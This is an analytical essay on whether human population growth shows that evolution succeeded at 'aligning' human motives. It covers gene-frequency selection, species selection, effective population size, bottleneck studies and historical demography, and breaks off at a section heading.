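TekhneMakre made the same distinction. He allowed that evolution comes closer to selecting for the total number of genes when a species' niche isn't full, but said that this doesn't last, because the species soon fills it. Smith and colleagues agree that in every biological population, high fitness leads to crowding, which lowers fitness again. TekhneMakre may have conceded too much, because allele A would spread through a growing population just as it does through a stable one, since its harm to others cancels out in both.

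Human population growth may be a poor guide to what selection has favoured, even though humans have had room to grow for much of the last 10,000 years. With the deer, the allele itself produced the extra growth. When the extra growth comes from a change in circumstances instead, population size and an allele's share of the gene pool can change independently. Suppose an allele protects children from an infection, so that 90% of carriers grow up and only 60% of other children do. The allele spreads fast. Then a vaccine arrives, and 95% of all children grow up. The population now grows faster than before, but the allele has stopped spreading.

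Growth affects selection in at least one way, by changing the value of having children early. For example, a slow-living type with 0.2 births a year and a death rate of 0.1 averages two offspring in a lifetime, and so does a fast-living type with double both rates. While there is room, the slow type grows at a rate of 0.1 a year and the fast type at 0.2, so the fast type gains share. Smith and colleagues say selection favours faster lives for this reason during recovery after a disaster. Even so, a biologist would have to compare the types to find this out, because they couldn't tell which was gaining from the total number of individuals.

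### Do Cannell's replies work?

Cannell's main reply to TekhneMakre is that the choice of measure makes no difference, because humans do well on any reasonable one. But share of the gene pool is a reasonable measure, and it doesn't give humans a score. Genes that all humans carry had a frequency of 100% when there were a few million people, and they still do. Where people carry different alleles, the alleles' shares always add up to 100%, so one share can grow only if others shrink, whether the population is growing or collapsing.

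When pressed, he falls back on a weaker claim. He says that his argument needs only a measure on which humans have not failed, and he counts extinction as failure. Humans pass that test, but so do chimpanzees, giant pandas and every other living species, so the argument no longer depends on there being eight billion humans. Anyone who treats human abundance as evidence of more than survival has to explain what else it shows.

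In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell compares a species to a company. He says that most of a company's innovation may come from competition among its staff, but that the company as a whole still largely pursues profit. But companies have owners who look at total profit and can dismiss a manager whose rise is ruining the business. Without owners, a firm that promoted whoever did best against colleagues might end up with many saboteurs. A gene pool has no owner, and allele A spreads because it does better than its rivals, as the saboteurs would.

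Cannell's side has a better point about extinction. One commenter imagined a gene that reduces a population from a million to ten while raising its own share to 100%, and asked what that share would be if the species died out. It would be zero divided by zero. Most people would call such a gene a failure, and some technical measures would also rate it poorly. For alleles that coexist for a long time, Smith and colleagues propose adding up each allele's copies over time, from its appearance to its extinction. An allele that soon destroyed its population would score badly. But they divide one allele's total by its rival's, so anything that doubled both totals would leave the result unchanged.

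Which alleles spread is also a separate question from what we should call success. Selection has no foresight, so the extinction that allele A will eventually cause does not slow its spread today. Cannell replies that an allele like A creates pressure for protection at a higher level, and he points to genomes' defences against retroviruses and transposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome). But individuals with those defences leave more offspring than individuals without them, so ordinary selection for a larger share explains the defences. The same is true of alleles that suppress sex-ratio distorters. When females are scarce, daughters have more offspring than sons do, so an allele that restores the missing daughters spreads with them.

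Allele A would be harder to stop. A new allele that undid A's harm for everyone would give its carriers no advantage over others, and if it lowered their fitness at all, it would be another allele like B. Only an allele that protected its own carriers would spread. Cannell would add that populations and species also compete, but whether that competition is strong enough to matter is a separate question.

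He also says that selection works on whole individuals, not on genes one at a time. This is largely right, but it doesn't show that selection rewards total numbers. The frequency equation also holds when $p$ is the share of a complete genotype, and doubling everyone's offspring still cancels out.

### The second premise

The argument from human numbers therefore can't rely on its second premise as it stands. When every allele gains equally from farming or clean water, the growth isn't evidence that selection favoured any of them or any motive they help to build. If an allele for wanting a large family and an allele for wanting none had both kept their shares while the population grew a thousandfold, both would have become more numerous.

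To show that selection has favoured a motive, we need to compare individuals who differ in it. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* describes research of this kind on chickadees, small birds that hide food and must find it again in winter. Spatial memory differs between populations with harsher and milder winters, and the difference is probably genetic, because it remains when researchers raise nestlings from both in identical conditions. Within populations, memory is partly heritable and affects how long a bird survives. These findings don't depend on the total number of chickadees. For humans, the comparable evidence is whether people with certain alleles or desires have more children than other people.

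Such comparisons can also mislead in the opposite direction, though. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* also notes that an ability can be essential to fitness even when individuals don't differ in it. If everyone wanted sex equally strongly, the covariance between that desire and the number of children would be zero and selection would not be changing the desire, even though people would have very few children without it.

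## Can the survival and spread of a whole species count as success?

Cannell judges humans as a species and counts only extinction as failure. In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* he argues that genes and species are separate replicators and that both evolve. Selection within a population doesn't reward total numbers, but if species also reproduce and compete, humans might be succeeding at that level. Biologists have a theory of this competition between species, called species selection, and we can roughly estimate how well humans are doing in it.

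### How selection can act on species

The American geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1970 that natural selection requires only that the members of a group differ, that their offspring resemble them, and that the differences affect how many offspring they leave. Species can meet all three conditions. They differ in size, diet and ways of breeding, a species that splits in two usually passes these traits to both halves, and some traits may make a species more likely to split or less likely to die out. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a two-part review by the palaeontologist David Jablonski, also holds that the logic of selection applies across biological levels.

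For a species, the counterpart of a birth is speciation and the counterpart of a death is extinction. If species of some type split at a rate $\lambda$ and die out at a rate $\mu$, their number grows at the rate

$$r = \lambda - \mu$$

which biologists call the net diversification rate. Types with a higher $r$ come to make up more of the world's species. The number of individuals in each species doesn't appear in the equation.

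Jablonski separates two processes that can produce this result. In strict species selection, the trait responsible is a property of the whole species, such as the size of its range. In what he calls effect macroevolution, it is a trait of individual organisms, such as body size. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* gives the example of grey squirrels that forage better than red squirrels and eventually drive them extinct. The grey species outlasts the red one only because individual grey squirrels outcompete individual red ones, so it seems wrong to say that selection acted on the species. The distinction is intuitive but hard to make precise.

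### Nightshades that reject their own pollen

The best-known measured case comes from the nightshade family, which includes potatoes, tomatoes and tobacco. Many nightshades are self-incompatible, meaning they reject their own pollen. The female part of the flower makes a toxin, which pollen can't neutralise if the pollen carries the same version of the gene responsible. Other nightshades have lost this system and can fertilise themselves.

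Within a species, a plant that fertilises itself has an advantage in passing on its genes. It passes on two sets of genes in each of its own seeds, while an outcrossing plant passes on one, and it can still send pollen to its neighbours. In the simplest case it leaves three sets of genes for every two left by an outcrosser, although inbred seedlings are often weaker, which reduces the advantage. Nightshades have many times lost self-incompatibility, the ability to reject their own pollen, and there is strong evidence that they have never regained it. Self-incompatible species are still common, though we would expect them to have dwindled away by now.

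In *Species selection maintains self-incompatibility* (2010), Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues proposed that differences in speciation and extinction rates make up for the losses. They estimated these rates separately for the two kinds of plant by fitting a model to the family's evolutionary tree. According to *The Tree of Sex consortium*, self-compatible species split more often than self-incompatible ones but die out much more often, so their net diversification rate is lower.

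Some invented rates show how this can preserve a trait that keeps disappearing. Suppose that, per million years, self-incompatible species split at a rate of 0.3 and die out at 0.1, while self-compatible species do both at 0.5. The net rates are then $r_I = 0.2$ and $r_C = 0$. Suppose also that self-incompatible species lose the system at a rate $q$ of 0.1. The self-incompatible share of the family settles at

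$$1 - \frac{q}{r_I - r_C} = 1 - \frac{0.1}{0.2} = 50\%$$

If the two net rates were equal, that share would instead halve about every seven million years.

Models like the original one often indicate that a trait affects diversification when the real cause is something else that varies across the tree. *Interaction among ploidy, breeding system and lineage diversification* (Zenil-Ferguson, Burleigh and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis with a newer tree and 651 of the family's roughly 3,000 species. Emma Goldberg and Boris Igić worked on both this study and the 2010 one, so it was not an independent check. It compared models in which diversification depends on self-incompatibility, on an unidentified "hidden" trait, or on both.

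Self-incompatible species still diversified faster, but every model with a hidden trait performed far better than the one without. The best models included both factors, and the data were about 600 million times more probable under them than under the model with only a hidden trait. This result depends on allowing the hidden trait to change more easily in one direction than the other. When the team required both directions to be equally easy, adding self-incompatibility made the model slightly worse. The team also checked whether the number of chromosome sets explained the difference instead, since doubling them destroys self-incompatibility in this family. Among self-compatible species, those with extra sets diversified at about the same rate as those without.

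The pattern extends beyond nightshades. *How rapidly do self‐compatible populations evolve selfing?* reports that studies of at least four plant families have found higher extinction and lower net diversification in self-compatible lineages. Why these lineages go extinct more often is still unclear.

Self-incompatibility is a trait of individual plants, so by Jablonski's definitions this is effect macroevolution. In the squirrel example, the better individuals made up the surviving species, but here the plants with the short-term advantage belong to the species that die out more often. Cannell is therefore right that selection among species can be real and can oppose selection within them.

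### How humans do by this measure

A species succeeds, as a species, by lasting a long time and leaving daughter species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has left none. Its eight billion members count as one species, as do the roughly 800 Tapanuli orangutans. The lineage that split from ours and later divided into chimpanzees and bonobos has two living species, while ours has one and bats have over a thousand.

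Neanderthals, Denisovans, *Homo naledi*, the small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* and the last *Homo erectus* were all alive at some point in the past 300,000 years, and all are now extinct. Judged as a whole, the human branch has done badly, because it had several species fairly recently and now has only one.

Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, which is not unusually long. Estimates from fossils put the average lifespan of a mammal species at around one million years, and some estimates are higher. *Homo erectus* lasted well over 1.5 million years. If the risk of extinction were constant and the average lifespan were one million years, a mammal species would have a chance of $e^{-0.3}$, or about 74%, of lasting as long as humans have so far.

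The size of the human population has some bearing on how long our species will last. Species that occupy a large area tend to survive longer, because a drought or an epidemic in one region can't kill all their members, and humans live on every continent. But we have also made weapons that no earlier mammal had to survive, and one of Cannell's commenters thinks we are almost powerful enough to cause our own extinction by accident. We therefore can't safely infer from our numbers that our risk of extinction is low.

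Even if humans survive for a very long time, that wouldn't show that their motives were the reason. Jablonski notes that selection among species can carry other traits along with the one being selected, which he calls hitchhiking. If humans survive because they are widespread, their other traits will survive too, including any desires that didn't help them survive.

Species selection is also too slow to have produced those desires. More than 10,000 human generations have lived in the past 300,000 years, and in each one, people with different inherited tendencies left different numbers of children. Only a handful of human species died out over the same period. A commenter arguing with Cannell attributes the vast majority of evolution's "optimization power" to competition between genes within a population. Another replies that species have always competed too, and points to the ancestor of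 all mammals as a winner. Both are right, but a drive as intricate as parental love takes many rounds of selection to evolve, and species selection has had very few.

A species can die out while many of its genes survive and spread. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, but before that they had children with our ancestors. People whose ancestry is mostly from outside Africa now get roughly 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Over more than six billion people, that adds up to as much DNA as over 100 million Neanderthals had, though the species probably never had more than some tens of thousands of members at once. Neanderthals failed by Cannell's test of extinction, but if success is measured by the number of gene copies, much of their DNA is more successful now than it ever was when they were alive.

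### Katja Grace and selection for existence

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, offered a broader standard in 2024. In her view, natural selection at its most general favours whatever tends to exist. Things do well by this standard if they arise easily or last, and best of all if they make many copies of themselves. Examples include genes, memorable ideas, tools that are easy to copy, and rocks at the bottoms of mountains.

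Selection in this sense shaped humans to exist, and Grace thinks we may be extraordinarily good at it. She finds it plausible that humanity, or some important part of what we are, will spread to other stars and galaxies and last for an immense time. This surprises her because very few kinds of thing could take over a universe, and we would be doing it with a jumble of urges that suited life 200,000 years ago. She also thinks there is a large chance that we will ruin this future.

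Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, replied that this is group selection relabelled as "existence". He wrote that selection favours relative fitness, and will favour individuals who are driving their group to extinction as long as their share of what remains of the group increases. He added that the Price equation has no term for total existence.

Gwern is right about what shaped human desires, but Grace's claim isn't quite group selection. A group selectionist says that humans have certain traits because groups with those traits outlasted other groups. Grace says that the things we see around us are the ones that are good at existing, which could be true even if groups had never competed. It is hard to see what would count against her claim, because everything that exists has managed to exist so far. The oldest known zircon crystals formed about 4.4 billion years ago, so they have lasted far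 longer than humans have, and someone who replied to Grace pointed out that a universe whose stars have all gone out would be more persistent still.

Grace's standard could be made meaningful in two ways. One is to compare humans with similar species, and by that test we are a fairly young mammal species with an unremarkable record. The other is to treat the standard as a forecast that could turn out false, and Grace does make such a forecast. But a forecast of a long future can't be evidence that human desires have already led to success.

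Even if the forecast comes true, we might learn little about our evolved drives from it, as another reply in the thread explains. People need to stay alive and have resources to pursue almost any goal, such as making music or getting rich. A species that didn't care about reproduction might therefore still spread through the galaxy because doing so helped it achieve other goals. And if its members had by then replaced their bodies with machines, as Grace's wording allows, they might carry no human DNA.

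### The missing ruins

Cannell takes the absence of ruins from earlier civilisations as evidence that intelligence seldom makes a species stop reproducing. This argument is about the past, so it doesn't depend on a forecast.

But we don't find any earlier successes either. If technological species had evolved many times before us, some would have lost interest in reproducing and left ruins. Others would have kept reproducing, and unless something else killed them, we would expect to share the planet with them. Since we find neither, the simplest explanation is that no earlier species got that far. In that case, there would be no ruins even if intelligence were nearly always fatal. A comment under Cannell's post similarly lists the rarity of intelligence as an alternative to the rarity of failure.

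An old civilisation might also be hard to find. Fossils form rarely, and erosion and the movement of the Earth's crust have destroyed or buried nearly all land surfaces more than a few million years old. In 2018 the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank concluded that an industrial society from tens of millions of years ago would leave mainly chemical changes in a thin layer of rock, which could look much like the effects of a natural climate upheaval. More recent ruins would be easier to find, but the species' reasons for having few children would still be hard to work out. Archaeologists have plenty of Neanderthal bones and tools, but still disagree about why Neanderthals disappeared.

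That leaves humans as the only known case. One success in one trial is weak evidence about how often such trials succeed. If 95% of intelligent species stopped reproducing and died out, there would still be a 5% chance that the first one anybody looked at had survived.

Our own species is also not a random sample, because, as Cannell grants, we wouldn't be here if our ancestors had failed. Their survival is therefore weak evidence for his conclusion. He relies instead on the absence of other species' ruins. He is right that such ruins would not have stopped us from existing, but their absence doesn't support his conclusion much either. Cannell suggests in a footnote that observer selection may even favour his conclusion, because successful civilisations probably run many simulations of their own history, and we might be living in one. That assumes that some civilisations succeed, which is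 part of what he is trying to show.

The human trial has also barely begun, because the contraceptive pill went on sale only in 1960, two or three generations ago. Cannell can fairly say that people left the conditions they evolved in when they took up farming about 10,000 years ago, and that they have kept having children through some 350 generations of villages, cities and empires. This rules out the idea that any large change in surroundings soon ends human reproduction. But if the pill had doomed us, and every generation from now on were a third smaller than the one before, eight billion people would still take about 1,600 years to dwindle to one, and there would be more than a billion of them throughout the first century.

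## What does the small effective population size of humans show?

Eight billion people carry only as much genetic diversity as geneticists would expect in a population of ten or twenty thousand, a number they call the human effective population size. Effective population size measures how strongly chance affects a gene pool, so the small human figure is not evidence against human success, even though most chimpanzee populations have a larger one. It matters to the argument from human numbers mainly because it shows that humans became abundant only recently.

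### From DNA to a population size

An allele's share can change through luck as well as selection. A parent passes on only one of their two copies of each gene to a given child, and some people die young or stay childless for reasons unrelated to their genes. Biologists call these random changes genetic drift. Drift is stronger in small populations, much as ten coin tosses are more likely than a thousand to come out 70% heads.

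Effective population size, $N_e$, is the size of an idealised population in which genetic drift would be as strong as it is in the real one. The idealised population stays the same size, its members mate at random, and they all have the same chance of leaving offspring. The census size is the number of individuals in the real population.

Geneticists estimate $N_e$ from nucleotide diversity, $\pi$, which is the share of sites at which two randomly chosen copies of the same stretch of DNA differ. An idealised population of $N_e$ members has $2N_e$ copies of each stretch. Any two of them have a chance of $1/(2N_e)$ of descending from the same copy in the previous generation, so on average we have to go back $2N_e$ generations to find their common ancestor. Two lines of descent lead from that ancestor to the present, which gives mutations $4N_e$ generations in which to make the copies differ.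 If $\mu$ is the chance of a mutation per site per generation, then

$$\pi \approx 4 N_e \mu$$

According to *Previously unmeasured genetic diversity explains part of Lewontin's paradox*, this formula comes from neutral theory and assumes that the vast majority of variants do not affect fitness.

Two copies of the human genome differ at about one site in 1,000 in people of African ancestry, and at slightly fewer in everyone else. Studies that compare children's DNA with their parents' put the mutation rate at about $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$. The effective size is then $0.001 / (4 \times 1.2 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 21,000. For a population in which two copies differ at a fraction 0.00075 of sites, it is about 16,000. Many older papers give 10,000 because they used a mutation rate about twice as high.

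Chimpanzees are far rarer than people, but most of them are more genetically diverse. *Bonobos Fall within the Genomic Variation of Chimpanzees* uses 15 regions of the genome to estimate effective population sizes of 35,400 for central chimpanzees, 23,400 for eastern chimpanzees, 11,100 for bonobos and 8,900 for western chimpanzees. These figures imply one of the older, higher estimates of the mutation rate. At that rate, the effective size for humans would be about 11,000, similar to that of bonobos.

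Some monkeys are much more genetically diverse than either. Pedersen, Bergman and colleagues (2026) compared 178 primate species in *Ubiquitous impact of natural selection on nucleotide diversity* and found the highest diversity in the white-nosed saki, a monkey from the Amazon. Its diversity is nearly nine times the human figure, and its estimated effective population size is about 288,000.

### Why the smallest generations matter most

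If humans had an effective size of eight billion, the formula would give 384 mutations for every site. At sites where mutations are harmless, two people's DNA would then be no more alike than two random sequences.

Diversity is so much lower because drift did most of its work when there were few people. A generation of size $N$ loses about $1/(2N)$ of its diversity to drift, so the losses are large in small generations and negligible in huge ones. To find the effective size over $t$ generations, we average these losses and convert the result back into a population size:

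$$\frac{1}{N_e} = \frac{1}{t}\left(\frac{1}{N_1} + \frac{1}{N_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N_t}\right)$$

The long-term effective size is the harmonic mean of the sizes in each generation, which, as *An addendum on effective population size* notes, is much more sensitive to small values than the ordinary average. Suppose a population has 10,000 members for nine generations and a billion in the tenth. The ordinary average is about 100 million, but the effective size is about 11,100. With nine generations of a billion and one of 10,000, the effective size is still only about 100,000.

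Growth stops most of the loss, but mutation replaces lost diversity very slowly. Even if drift removed nothing, mutation would add only $2\mu$, or $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$, to human diversity in each generation. Over the roughly 400 generations since farming began, that comes to about 0.00001, or 1% of the diversity people have now. Doubling today's diversity would take more than 40,000 generations, or about a million years.

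French Canadians show the same pattern on a smaller scale. They descend mostly from a few thousand settlers who arrived fewer than 20 generations ago, and their numbers then grew very quickly. According to *Whole-Exome Sequencing Reveals a Rapid Change*, they are still less genetically diverse than people in France.

### Other causes of the gap

Unequal family sizes also reduce effective size, because a few parents supply a large part of the next generation's genes. In a stable population, where people average two surviving children, $N_e$ is roughly $4N/(V+2)$, where $V$ is the variance in the number of children. If a third of people had six children each and the rest had none, $V$ would be 8, and a population of 10,000 would have an effective size of about 4,000.

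Division into groups can raise or lower a species' effective size. If isolated groups all survive, each keeps a different set of alleles, and the species as a whole stays more diverse than a single mixed population would. This is probably one reason chimpanzees are so diverse as a species. Western chimpanzees separated from the others about 510,000 years ago, according to an estimate in *Analysis of Chimpanzee History Based on Genome Sequence Alignments* (Caswell, Mallick and colleagues, 2008). But if groups often die out and their neighbours resettle the land, everyone ends up descending from a few surviving groups, and diversity falls.

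Both causes may explain a pattern in human Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son. The effective number of men fell sharply in much of the world a few thousand years ago, even though the human population was growing and the effective number of women kept rising. Some researchers attributed the fall to wars that killed whole clans of related men. *Patrilineal segmentary systems provide a peaceful explanation for the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome bottleneck* uses simulations to show that the effective number of men can fall a long way without violence if some male lines have more sons than others and villages split so that related men stay together.

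Selection also reduces diversity at sites near the ones it acts on. When selection removes a harmful mutation, it removes the DNA around it too, and when a helpful mutation spreads, the DNA around it also spreads and replaces other versions. The effect is strongest where chromosomes rarely exchange pieces. Pedersen and colleagues found that diversity in those parts of primate genomes was on average 40% lower than in the parts that exchange pieces most.

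None of these causes comes close to explaining why the human census size is 400,000 times the effective size, so most of the gap must be due to history. A large gap is not unusual. The fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* has an estimated population of more than 100 trillion, but its diversity is only about ten times that of humans. Geneticists call this mismatch between population size and diversity Lewontin's paradox. Buffalo (2021) compared 172 groups of animals in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size* and concluded that selection on nearby sites couldn't account for the mismatch. Charlesworth and Jensen (2022) suggest in *How Can We Resolve Lewontin's Paradox?* that many species are still far from the diversity their present numbers would eventually produce, as humans certainly are.

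### Did our ancestors nearly die out?

A single effective size is an average over a very long time. To see how the size changed, geneticists estimate when the two copies of each stretch of a person's DNA last had a common ancestor. A period with unusually many common ancestors looks like a period when the population was small. *Introgression makes waves in inferred histories of effective population size* (2017) reports that the histories inferred from all modern human genomes are much the same before 100,000 years ago, with a low point around 500,000 to 800,000 years ago and a peak around 200,000 years ago.

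These histories can be badly misleading. In *Can genomic analysis actually estimate past population size?*, Bansal and Nichols (2025) simulated a population of constant size, divided into partly isolated groups, and the standard software reported a steep decline. Two copies from the same group often have a recent common ancestor, which makes the recent population look small. Copies whose ancestors lived in different groups can have a common ancestor only further back in time, where migration puts their lines in the same group, and this makes the older population look large. *On the importance of being structured* (2015) applies the same reasoning to human history, using simulations of ten groups in which only the migration rate changes.

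Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* that the population of human ancestors fell from about 98,000 breeding individuals to about 1,280 around 930,000 years ago and stayed that small for 117,000 years. They applied a new method, FitCoal, to the genomes of 3,154 living people. FitCoal starts from the number of variants that occur once in the sample, the number that occur twice, and so on, and searches for the population history that best predicts these counts.

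FitCoal detected the crash in all ten African populations and in none of the forty non-African ones, even though both groups had the same ancestors until well after the supposed crash. When Hu and colleagues simulated a population that went through the crash and later left Africa, FitCoal did not detect the crash, apparently because the migrants' descendants have too few lineages that go back that far. After adjusting the method, they found a similar crash in 19 of the non-African populations.

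Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, tested FitCoal on genomes simulated from a known history. They constructed that history to have only a mild decline but produce almost the same tally of variants as the crash. Two other methods recovered roughly the true history, but FitCoal inferred a severe crash. Hu and colleagues had concluded from their own tests, including one with a gradual decline, that FitCoal didn't produce false crashes. But they had not tried a history chosen to mimic their result, which is a much harder test.

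Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, also found that a model without the crash fits the data better than the one with it. Before these two studies, a scientist had told the news agency AFP that population geneticists were "pretty much unanimous" in finding the claim unconvincing (Lawler, 2023).

The claim has some outside support. *Hominin population bottleneck coincided with migration from Africa* discusses it alongside a separate argument for a crash, based on the ages of early human sites in Eurasia. But that argument dates the crash to about 1.1 million years ago, some 200,000 years earlier. A milder decline is more plausible. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* finds that 19% of the DNA regions it examined had common ancestors more than two million years old, compared with the roughly 2% expected if effective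 population size had stayed at 10,000. A drop from 100,000 to 10,000 about a million years ago would explain the difference, though population structure might explain it too.

### The traces of recent growth

Recent growth has hardly changed total diversity, but it has greatly increased the number of rare variants. A new mutation starts with one copy, which drift can easily remove. The chance that it vanishes within one generation is about 37% in a stable population and about 14% in a population that doubles every generation.

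In 2012 the geneticists Alon Keinan and Andrew Clark pointed out that humans had multiplied at least a thousandfold in 400 generations, which should have left a large excess of rare variants. The same year, Jacob Tennessen and colleagues reported more than 500,000 single-letter variants in the protein-coding genes of 2,440 people, and 86% of these had a frequency below 0.5%. Larger studies have found the same pattern. In 2021 the American TOPMed programme reported more than 400 million variants in 53,831 genomes. Of these, 97% had a frequency below 1%, and 46% occurred in just one person.

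Gao and Keinan (2014), in *High burden of private mutations due to explosive human population growth*, tested whether growth was needed to explain the excess by counting how many of the variants in a newly sequenced person were missing from a large existing sample. Models without recent growth predicted too few such variants, and adding growth greatly improved the fit.

Rare variants add very little to nucleotide diversity. Two randomly chosen copies of a site differ half the time if half of all copies carry the variant, but only 0.1% of the time if one copy in 2,000 carries it. A population can therefore have hundreds of millions of variants and still have low diversity.

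Geneticists can also measure recent effective size from long stretches of DNA that two people inherited from the same ancestor. Chromosomes exchange pieces in each generation, which shortens these stretches, so the longest ones come from the most recent ancestors. *Ancestry-specific recent effective population size in the Americas* explains that the more of these stretches people share, the smaller the population must recently have been. *Dutch population structure across space, time and GWAS design* used this method to estimate that the effective size of the Dutch population over the last few generations was several million people, about a third of the census population. We would expect about that ratio if everyone reproduced at the same age, since a human lifetime spans about three generations.

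### More mutations, and selection on smaller differences

Population growth has changed both how selection works and how much variation it can act on. Each child is born with about 70 new mutations, so about 130 million births a year produce some nine billion mutations, or about three for every position in the genome. Any particular single-letter change would arise about once in 300,000 years in a population of 10,000, but it arises dozens of times per generation among eight billion people. Somebody alive today therefore probably already has any given single-letter change that would help its carriers.

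A large effective size also lets selection act on smaller advantages. Drift largely determines an allele's fate unless its advantage is greater than about $1/(2N_e)$. When $N_e$ is 10,000, that means one extra surviving child for every 20,000 that other people have. When $N_e$ is a million, one extra in two million is enough. Pedersen and colleagues argue that positive selection should leave stronger marks on the genomes of more numerous species, both because more mutations arise and because weakly beneficial ones have a better chance of spreading.

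The second effect has had little time to matter in humans. An allele with an advantage of one in 20,000 would have risen in frequency from 1% to about 1.02% since farming began. Cannell expects selection to favour a desire for descendants if other drives start to fail. A large population makes it more likely that the necessary alleles exist, but it doesn't make a weakly favoured allele spread faster.

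### Low diversity is not failure

Central chimpanzees have a larger effective size than people, but this is not a good argument against Cannell. A population of 10,000 in which every couple raised two children would have an effective size of nearly 20,000, because $V$ would be zero, even though nobody in it would be reproducing especially well. If some couples raised ten children and others none, the effective size would fall, although selection can be strongest under these conditions.

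Effective size is more useful as evidence about the past. The human population was small for most of our species' history, and the 400 generations since farming began are less than 4% of all human generations. There may have been many more people than the genetic estimates, because effective size isn't a headcount. But even if there were fifty people for each member of the effective population, the total would have been about one million, or one person for every 8,000 alive today.

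A population that stays small for so long can hardly have been growing. If early humans had increased by just 0.1% per generation, they would have multiplied more than 20,000-fold in 10,000 generations. Couples must therefore have averaged almost exactly two surviving children, with losses in bad times cancelling gains in good ones. The drives that people still have today kept the species going without making it abundant.

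So selection shaped human motives before there were billions of people, and the later growth can't be why those motives spread. Genomes can't show whether the motives caused that growth, because rare variants accumulate whether a population grows through more births or fewer infant deaths.

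## Did humans multiply because they had more children or because fewer died?

A human population grows when the average woman has more than one daughter who lives long enough to have children herself. This can happen because women give birth more often or because more of their daughters survive. Both have happened at different times, but the largest increase, from about 1.6 billion people in 1900 to more than eight billion today, came mainly from falling death rates.

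### The arithmetic of growth

Demographers use two measures to separate births from deaths. The total fertility rate, $F$, is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current birth rates. The net reproduction rate, $R$, is the number of daughters per woman who survive to childbearing age. Women give birth to about 105 boys for every 100 girls, so girls make up about 49% of births. If $s$ is the share of girls who survive to childbearing age, then

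$$R \approx F \times 0.49 \times s$$

When $R$ is 1, each generation of women just replaces itself. Very different combinations of births and deaths can give the same result:

| | Births per woman | Girls who survive | Surviving daughters per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many births, many deaths | 6 | 35% | 1.0 |
| Many births, few deaths | 5 | 80% | 2.0 |
| Few births, few deaths | 2.2 | 94% | 1.0 |

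Women in the second population have fewer children than women in the first, yet the second population doubles every generation. Most countries have moved from the first row to the third over the past 250 years, and their populations grew as they did so. Demographers call this shift the demographic transition.

If $T$ is the average age at which women have their daughters, usually about 28, a population with steady birth and death rates eventually grows each year by roughly

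$$r \approx \frac{\ln R}{T} = \frac{\ln F + \ln 0.49 + \ln s}{T}$$

With two surviving daughters per woman, a population grows 2.5% a year. The growth rate is a sum with separate terms for births and survival, so we can work out how much each contributed to a change in growth.

The world's population growth rate peaked at over 2% a year in 1963 and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* puts world fertility at about 5.3 births per woman in 1963 and 3.3 in 1990. The growth rate therefore peaked before the long fall in fertility was under way. The number of people added each year kept rising until about 1990, even though women were having far fewer children by then, because the large number of girls from the 1960s had grown up and there were many more mothers.

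### Why foragers didn't fill the Earth

The human population hardly grew over the long run before farming, but the hunter-gatherers anthropologists have studied tend to multiply quickly. *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history* (Gurven and Davison, 2019) compared birth and death rates in ten small-scale societies, five of them hunter-gatherers living in relative isolation. All ten populations were growing, and the hunter-gatherers averaged 1.1% a year. At 1% a year, 100 people would become 7.5 billion in less than 2,000 years. The world's population grew by only about 0.07% a year between 7,000 and 500 years ago, even though many people had taken up farming by then.

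Differences in births can greatly affect how fast forager populations grow. The Hadza of Tanzania and the Ju/'hoansi (or !Kung) of the Kalahari have almost the same life expectancy, about 34 years, but Hadza women average 6.2 births and Ju/'hoansi women 4.3. The Hadza population was growing by 1.4% a year, compared with 0.2% for the Ju/'hoansi. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* describes the !Kung as having roughly four children per mother, about half of whom survive and reproduce, which is close to replacement.

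To keep their populations from growing, most ancient foragers would have needed implausibly few births or implausibly many deaths compared with recent ones. For the average population in the sample to stop growing, fertility would have to fall from 6.0 births to 3.8, or life expectancy from 35 years to 21. Only 7 of 75 small-scale societies without modern birth control average fewer than four births, and a life expectancy of 21 is closer to that of wild chimpanzees. Gurven and Davison also found that ordinary good and bad years make too little difference to stop growth.

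Gurven and Davison then tested whether occasional catastrophes could prevent long-run growth. They assumed that a war, famine or epidemic would triple child mortality and multiply adult mortality by ten for a year. At the average birth and death rates of the five hunter-gatherer groups, such catastrophes would have to happen every ten years to prevent growth. If women had five births instead of about six, and everyday mortality were a fifth higher, one every 60 years would be enough. Gurven and Davison favour this kind of combination, though they acknowledge that anthropologists have little direct evidence of such severe catastrophes among foragers.

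The archaeological record shows much steadier growth, which is what we would expect even if prehistoric forager numbers had fluctuated wildly. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen 2020) includes estimates of 0.04% a year for prehistoric foragers in Australia and the same for those in Wyoming and Colorado. Archaeologists derive such figures from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period, assuming that more people leave more remains to date. Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that repeatedly boomed and crashed, then generated the radiocarbon dates it might have left, which revealed only the long-term average.

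Tax records show booms and crashes among Sámi communities in northern Norway and Finland that still lived largely by hunting and fishing. During periods of growth in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, these communities grew by 1–3% a year. War reversed much of this growth in some communities around 1580. Another crash, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth, and people complained of hunger and a shortage of game at the time. Tallavaara and Jørgensen therefore think that the productivity of the environment limited how many foragers could live in a place over the long run.

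Food limits and catastrophes can both explain why foragers remained few. Either way, human reproductive drives were already strong enough to produce growth of 1% a year or more in good conditions, so the population could become large without stronger drives.

### Farming brought more births, and then more deaths

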